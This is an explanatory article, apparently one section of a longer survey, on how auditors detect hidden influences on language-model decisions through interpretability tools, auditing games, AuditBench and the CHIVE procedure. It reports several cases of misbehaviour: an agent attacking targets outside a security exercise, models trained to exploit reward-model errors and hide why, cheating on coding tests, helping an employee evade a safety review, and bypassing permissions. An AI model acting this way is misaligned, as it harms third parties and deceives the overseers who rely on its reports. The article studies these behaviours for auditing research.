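This has the same form as the proxy test by Kilbertus and colleagues, but it is too strict for many tasks. An agent in a security exercise is invited to break into a practice network, but breaking into a hospital's network would be a crime. An agent that treats the two alike is either useless for the exercise or dangerous outside it. Permission is a better reason for treating them differently than whether the situation is real. It serves as a resolving variable, one through which an influence on the decision is acceptable.

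On that view, Mythos 5 had no excuse even if its belief was sincere. The maintainer was outside the exercise, so an attack would have broken the rules whether the maintainer was real or simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues make the same point about GPT-6 Astra, which correctly identified that it was in a simulation but made attacks that were out of scope even there. They advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. An auditor can then judge the conduct without knowing what the agent believed, but still needs to know this to predict how the agent will behave in real use.

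Graders' preferences are harder to classify as forbidden or legitimate grounds for a decision. Developers build graders to steer models, so a model that responds to what graders reward is partly doing what its training was meant to achieve. Højmark and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing only cases where the grader's preferences conflict with those of the user or developer. Even in these cases, the objection to following the grader depends on whom the model goes against. Few people would mind if a model ignored its developer's taste in quotation marks to satisfy a grader, but more would object if it broke a promise to a supervisor.

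## Searching for influences nobody has named in advance

In most tests so far, the auditor already suspected a particular influence, such as race, a college, or an agent's belief that its target was simulated. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model list possible influences, but they studied single decisions on short applications. When an agent does something odd in the middle of a long task, its developers may have no list of possible influences to test.

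Open-ended search is harder partly because there are so many candidates. If a prompt contains 50 facts, an auditor can edit them one at a time, but there are also 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to test. Pairs matter because, under the masked rule, the effect of district averages out to zero unless the auditor also looks at interest. With a Bonferroni correction for all 20,875 tests, each would have to be significant at the 0.00024% level.

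Auditors also have no labels for training a probe to detect a feature that hasn't occurred to anyone. When they arrive at an explanation, they seldom have a correct answer to compare it with. Researchers get round this last problem either by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether auditors find it, or by measuring which edits change a model's ordinary behaviour.

### Turning activations into words

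Auditors without a suspect often start with a tool that describes a model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations h as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

in which almost every weight a is zero. A person or a language model then labels each direction, usually by looking at the texts that give it the highest weight. The result is a short list of topics for each word the model reads or writes.

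One of the tools that Donnelly and colleagues tried is an activation oracle, which lets an auditor ask any question about a model's activations. But the question itself may suggest the answer. If the auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes just because that is plausible.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works without being given a question. A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns that model's activations, h, into a text, z, and the second turns z back into a list of numbers, R(z). Training minimizes the average squared error, ‖h − R(z)‖². The reconstruction score is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the variance of the activations, so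 always guessing the average activations would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The paper's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward an NLA for writing true statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often correct when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring words rather than appearing in isolation. They could check only claims about the text the model had read, and nobody can check claims about what the model "believed" in the same way.

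The tool can still reveal an influence that few auditors would have listed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. In one case the NLA's texts referred to Russian before the prompt had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. The model apparently chose its language by guessing a latent attribute, the user's native language.

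### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, auditors search for a hidden behaviour that was deliberately trained into a model. The best-known example is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model first learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to this study, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Three of four human teams discovered the objective.

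To win this game, the auditor has to find what connects the odd habits rather than just list them. The connection is that the model has learned that these habits exploit errors in its scoring.

Other researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have mainly helped the agents search for incriminating documents.

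Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with tools they had trained only on general text. Agents that could talk to the model and read NLA texts identified the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA texts that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

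Three details weaken this result. NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned specific habits but never reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also began as a copy of a model that had learned about the Oxford study, so a reference to the study may come from that inherited knowledge rather than from the activations being described. Such a reference would still help an auditor discover the objective, but it would not show that the objective influenced a particular answer. Finally, agents that could search only the first stage of the training data found the documents almost at once, with no benefit from the NLA. Agents with all of the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages.

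### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing tools on a single planted objective shows little about how they perform in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

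An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, written by a helper model | 53.2% |
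| Opening words forced on the model's answer, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of an earlier automated test | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to a model's internals, but they worked only because a second language model produced a wide variety of inputs. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the tools did no better than chatting with the model.

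Tools that use activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, helped on the easiest models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from an average of 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

One planted behaviour closely resembles a decision based on a forbidden trait. The model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to mention an employer. When the agent made the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the models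 with the weaker training against confession.

The agent, Haiku 4.5, did not always guess correctly even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had never learned, which misled the agent. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

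Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from activations. Training on a narrow subject tends to leave obvious traces, so an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. An ordinary model's odd behaviour often depends on something in the prompt, so the concept behind it does not stand out from the others the prompt activates.

### Explaining ordinary mistakes

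Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their procedure, called CHIVE, starts from real conversations between users and chatbots and works as follows:

1. **Sample.** Give the model thousands of prompts and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether any given response shows the behaviour.
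3. **Investigate.** Have an agent propose possible causes and test them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, collect new responses and count how many show the behaviour.
4. **Verify.** Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard weak cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 responses.

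The agent renamed the inputs to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought the error back, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had relied on what the names usually mean instead of working through the arithmetic.

Other causes were just as hard to foresee. One model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. Another model helped an employee get round a safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

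Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. They leave out claims about edits with effects in between, which avoids most of the cases where chance could decide the label. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference in its rate between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points.

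The false claims are plausible because the agent had judged each one worth testing. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, claims they could not reproduce and edits that changed more than one thing. For Gemma, this filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

These thresholds would miss some of the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring and lending, most of which were only a few points. If a name changed the chance of approval by 4 points on every application, CHIVE would record no effect. If the name changed approvals by 4 points on average because it nearly always reversed the decision on a few borderline applications, CHIVE could find the influence by investigating one of them.

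### Reading the transcript works as well

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and NLAs. A predictor model read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of the tools, which it could use up to five times. The table shows the AUC for claims about Gemma with three predictors.

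| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers allowed more uses of each tool, showed the predictor more of the text's activations at a time, and ran another model overnight to search for better instructions. They also repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and on a reasoning model. The tools still did not help. Each of the four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

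The texts did affect the predictor's estimates. In one case, Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's texts never mentioned the difference between programs that can and cannot generate text. After reading them, the predictor lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%, and Gemma did keep its recommendation.

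In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. But xqc is a well-known streamer, and the NLA's texts mentioned famous streamers. With these texts, the predictor put the chance that the edit would matter at 32%, down from 56%.

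Karvonen and colleagues traced the problem to the tools' outputs, which almost always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, the NLA texts that the predictor had requested stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). Applying the NLA to every word of every transcript raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they were mostly redundant, and adding them to the predictor's own estimate raised the AUC by only 0.001.

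As with the X-ray probes, finding that a model encodes information doesn't prove that the model uses it. An NLA can show that "max" and "min" are present in Gemma's activations, but not what Gemma would have done without them.

The test is itself biased in favour of transcripts, because a model generated every claim by reading the prompt and the responses. Causes that a reader could guess are therefore probably overrepresented, and an influence that leaves no mark on the text would seldom have reached the list.

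### The limits of the negative result

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can answer their questions without a tool, by making the edit and seeing what happens. They chose such questions so that they could check the tools' answers. In practice, developers use the tools where no such check exists, for example to decide whether a model's unstated suspicion of being tested drove its decision.

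The behaviours were also fairly simple, often coding mistakes or strange choices in a story. A model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make its activations easier to read. The tools could also only read activations. Activation patching and steering were excluded because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to foresee. The finding is therefore not evidence against the interventions that Vig and colleagues used.

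In a shorter account of the work, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. Anthropic may state in such a report that a model viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as forbidden, which is a causal claim. They conclude that anyone who uses these tools to make such claims should treat the claims as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them.

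They also doubt that the tools are needed to think of explanations. They described four behaviours from the NLA research, including the sudden switch to Russian, to two older Claude models that could not have read about them. In at least 60% of attempts, the model's first three guesses included the NLA's explanation.

Sheshadri and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that finding the right hypothesis is hard and checking it is easy. Their agent in AuditBench did not know which behaviour to look for, whereas the other group's Claude models were given a description of the behaviour and only had to explain it. An auditor of a deployed agent may face both problems, first noticing that something is wrong and then working out which of several plausible causes is responsible.

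### Training a model to answer questions about itself

Since CHIVE produces thousands of edits with known effects, Karvonen and colleagues also used them as training data. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour.

The researchers next tested the models on an influence that the training had not covered. A user described a dispute, stated an opinion about who was at fault, and asked for the model's view. The researchers then asked the model whether its answer would change if the opinion were removed. The answer would in fact change in half of the cases.

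| Model | Said yes when the opinion had mattered | Said yes when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% |

Training greatly improved the smaller model's answers. The larger model still denied most of the influence, so its denials were little evidence that an influence was absent. On new claims about ordinary behaviour, both models ranked the edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same transcripts.

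Training may have taught the models only to predict themselves as an outsider would. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers also trained models to write open-ended explanations, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones by confidently describing effects that did not occur.

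*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports better results from a different setup. The researchers added a second role, called an observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same parameters as the assistant that talks to users, but it only answers questions about that assistant, in the third person. The researchers first trained it on questions about what the assistant would do next and about traits that hidden instructions had given the assistant. A later stage included questions produced with CHIVE.

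The researchers tested the observer on lying, cheating on code, giving in to a user's opinion, and letting irrelevant information about someone's values affect a numerical estimate. Its average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.864 for training the assistant to be honest, 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript, 0.796 for an activation oracle, and 0.776 for asking the untrained assistant. When the observer reasoned before answering, its AUC fell to 0.823, no better than an outside model that also reasoned. The researchers attribute much of the fall to the format, because a stated probability is coarser than one read from the model's output.

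They also trained two larger outside models on the same questions and answers, but these reached only 0.684 and 0.647. They take this as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's internals, which conflicts with what Karvonen and colleagues found. This comparison is less clean than that of Karvonen and colleagues, who compared two models of similar size in both directions. Both larger models also did worse after this training than a different outside model that had received none, so the training may have suited them badly.

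An observer also answers only the questions it is asked. The tests all used yes/no questions, some were small (40 cases of cheating on code), and none measured whether the observer could name an influence unprompted. An observer could make it less work to check a long list of suspected influences, but somebody must still write the list. The researchers warn against rewarding the assistant based on what the observer reports, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

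### Causes spread over many steps

CHIVE used conversations of at most 8,000 characters and responses of at most 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). By contrast, an agent may take hundreds of actions, and each one changes what it sees next.

Suppose the bank's agent reads an applicant's district at the start, writes "probably settled" in its notes, and approves the loan 200 steps later. Editing the district just before the decision would not change the outcome, because the agent now relies on its note. Editing it at the start might change the decision, but it might also change which documents the agent opens and whom it contacts. The auditor could measure the total effect of district by repeating the task many times, but could not easily tell which later step the effect passed through. Testing a single edit with thirty repetitions of a 200-step task takes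 6,000 steps.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues ran into these problems in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* with an agent that navigated websites. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and received a list of the possible actions on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% targeted a button or field that was not on the list.

A paired test requires two runs that differ in only one respect. The researchers tried to create them by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen. In 62% of cases, the agent picked another valid action instead of inventing one. After one step, the two runs were usually on such different pages that comparing them made little sense. Live websites make comparison even harder because they may respond differently to the same action on another day.

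A probe could also predict an invented action, with an AUC of 0.80, before the agent had written any part of it. Steering along the probe's direction prevented up to 85% of the invented actions but also spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers changed only the format of the list of actions. They had found a direction that influenced the error in one version of the agent, but had not learned why the agent made the error.

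Long tasks also contain more places to look than auditors can examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness by applying their NLA to 50 random tokens from each transcript. If a thought is detectable at only 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. In one test where the model wrote that it suspected an evaluation, the NLA detected the suspicion less often than a reader of the transcript did.

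### What developers make of these tools

Developers want such tools more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. The team adds that investigations of misconduct often depend on which features of the situation drove a model's decisions. It has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now monitors its models using tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
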